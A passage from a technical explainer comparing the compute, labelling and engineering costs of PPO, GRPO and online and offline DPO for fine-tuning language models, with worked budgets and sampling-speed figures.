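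$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity with unlimited rollouts and $\nu$ measures the noise. A value model usually lowers $\nu$, but its errors also lower $c$. Suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, while PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 300$. With 128 rollouts, the similarity is 0.34 for GRPO and 0.44 for PPO. With 2,048 rollouts, it is 0.82 for GRPO and 0.75 for PPO. The two methods are level at about 940 rollouts.

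For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on computer-terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Training the value model beforehand took about 50 more, so PPO's total was still less than half of GRPO's. With 2,048 rollouts per update, however, GRPO matched PPO's accuracy using 18% to 29% less computing. On short mathematics solutions, PPO had an advantage only with small batches.

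This supports using PPO when computing is limited, but less so when labels are scarce. Wei and colleagues used verifiers for the rewards and gave the value model information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer and a worked solution in mathematics. A developer with few labels can't provide this information for most problems.

### What makes sampling cheaper

Better software has made sampling much faster without changing the training method. *Olmo 3* reports the effect of three improvements, added one at a time, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs for sampling:

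| Sampling software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Previous version | 881 |
| Starts a new solution as soon as one finishes | 975 |
| Also coordinates the GPUs more efficiently | 1,358 |
| Also updates the policy's weights while solutions are in progress | 2,949 |

The first improvement matters because solutions vary in length. If a whole batch waits for a 32,000-token solution when the average is about 14,600, up to 54% of the computing is wasted. The last improvement had the largest effect, but with it, an older version of the policy may generate the beginning of a solution and a newer version the end. *Olmo 3* found no loss of accuracy from this.

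Asynchronous training goes further by running sampling and training at the same time. In *MOLT* (2026), 12,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 69 hours with asynchronous training and 165 hours without it, on the same 16 GPUs. Halfway through, accuracy on five mathematics tests was 48.8% with asynchronous training and 48.9% without it. Semi-online DPO allows the same overlap. With 100 updates between refreshes, the developer can generate the solutions for all 100 in parallel.

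PPO is more sensitive to old rollouts because its value model also has to be kept up to date. When Ivison and colleagues sampled 512 responses at a time instead of 64, training became unstable until they recalculated the value predictions before each update. With that fix, the run took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Sampling four responses to each prompt recovered half of the drop in score, but took 32 hours.

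### Tuning and failed runs

A published training time usually covers one successful run, but developers also spend computing time on unsuccessful ones. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tested three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates. At nine hours per run, running all nine combinations in full would take 81 hours, about as long as a single PPO run with its reward model.

PPO also has more settings to test. The same group tried four KL penalties, several batch sizes, repeated updates on the same rollouts and up to three passes over the prompts. Extra passes didn't help and occasionally made training collapse. The best KL penalty was 0.05 with the smaller reward model and 0.0325 with the larger one, so a developer who replaces the reward model may have to tune PPO again. Lian found that accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the KL penalty, so it is risky to choose a penalty after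 testing only two or three values.

Online DPO does not use a value model, but it still needs tuning. Lanchantin and colleagues made it more stable by increasing epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits updates when gradients are tiny. This slowed learning, so they adjusted other settings to compensate. Larger projects also lose time to hardware problems. The final reinforcement learning runs for the first 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* reasoning model took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability.

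### The price of labels

Labelling prices vary so much by subject that the figures here are only assumptions. Suppose an expert earns $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to judge a solution, two minutes to judge a step, or half an hour to work out the answer to a new problem.

| Label | Assumed time | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| One solution judged right or wrong | 10 minutes | $10 |
| One step | 2 minutes | $2 |
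| Every step of an 11-step solution | 22 minutes | $22 |
| The answer to one problem | 30 minutes | $30 |

Having an expert judge one solution costs $10, as much as five H100-hours at $2 each. If the GPU generates 1,500 tokens per second, it can write 13,500 solutions of 2,000 tokens each in those five hours. Having a second expert judge every solution would double the cost of labelling.

Testing also requires labels. Lanchantin and colleagues set aside 1,980 problems with known answers for validation, enough to measure 70% accuracy to within about two percentage points. A developer pays for an answer key only once, but without one, each new version of the policy needs fresh judgements. Judging 200 solutions from one version would cost $2,000 and leave a margin of error of about six percentage points.

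### A budget for 2,000 judged solutions

Suppose a team has a 7-billion-parameter policy and 500 problems, with four expert-judged solutions to each. At $10 per judgement, the labels cost $20,000. The team holds back 100 problems, with all their solutions, to test the reward model on problems it hasn't seen, and trains on the other 1,600 judgements. It also has 10,000 problems without labels.

If half the solutions are right and the results are independent, about 350 of the 400 training problems have both right and wrong solutions. These problems provide about 1,200 pairs for offline DPO. The reward model can learn from all 1,600 judgements, including those for problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong.

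Offline DPO makes three passes over its pairs. Online DPO and PPO both make five passes over the unlabelled problems and sample four solutions to each problem per pass, which comes to 400 million tokens in all. Online DPO trains on only the highest- and lowest-scoring solutions in each group of four, while PPO trains on all four.

The budget assumes that an H100 generates 1,500 tokens per second, close to the 1,583 that Wei and colleagues measured for a smaller model on terminal tasks. For training speed, it uses the 7,700 tokens per second per GPU that *Olmo 3* reports for pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model. It also assumes that scoring text is three times as fast as training on it.

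| GPU-hours for one run | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing solutions | 0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Scoring them with the reward model | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Running the reference policy | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Training the policy | 0.5 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Training the value model | 0 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Total | 0.6 | 88.5 | 112.5 |

Fitting the reward model adds only about 0.1 GPU-hours because there are few labels. PPO uses 27% more compute than online DPO, and both use over 100 times as much as offline DPO.

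To estimate the full cost, we assume ten runs per method, including tuning and failures. We also assume that an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs 20 hours for offline DPO, 60 for online DPO and 100 for PPO.

| Cost | Offline DPO | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 judged solutions | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Computing for ten runs | $12 | $1,770 | $2,250 |
| Judging 200 of the final policy's solutions | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
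| Engineering | $2,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $24,012 | $29,770 | $34,250 |

Labels are the largest cost in every column, and engineering accounts for most of the difference between methods. A team that already has working PPO code would avoid much of that engineering cost.

### When to buy more labels

This team would gain little by spending money on labels instead of computing. Choosing offline DPO would save $2,238 on computing, enough to buy about 224 more judgements. If the error of a model fitted to $n$ labels is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, going from 1,600 to 1,824 labels reduces it by only 6%. The team would also give up training on unlabelled problems and new solutions.

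The decision is closer if the team has to build its PPO system from scratch. The full difference of $10,238 would buy about 1,020 judgements and reduce the error by 22%. Online DPO is a reasonable compromise here, because it still uses the unlabelled problems and costs $4,480 less than PPO.

As models and solutions grow, buying more labels becomes a better use of money than running PPO. With a 32-billion-parameter policy and 20,000-token solutions, the ten PPO runs would cost about $103,000, assuming that the cost per token rises in proportion to model size. The same money would buy 10,300 judgements at $10 each, more than five times the original set, although experts may charge more to read longer solutions. Spending that much on sampling against a reward model fitted to 1,600 judgements would make little sense.

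Before a long run, the team can test with little computing whether more labels would help. It can fit one reward model to 800 judgements and another to all 1,600, then compare their accuracy on the 400 held back. If the second is clearly more accurate, more labels would probably help. If the two are about equal, more computing may be the better choice, as long as experts agree that the policy's latest solutions are improving. If the reward model's scores rise but the experts see no improvement, the next labels should go to recent solutions.

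If the problems have answers that a program can check, the team should consider buying those answers instead of judgements. For $20,000, it could buy answers to about 667 problems at $30 each, and a verifier could replace the reward model.
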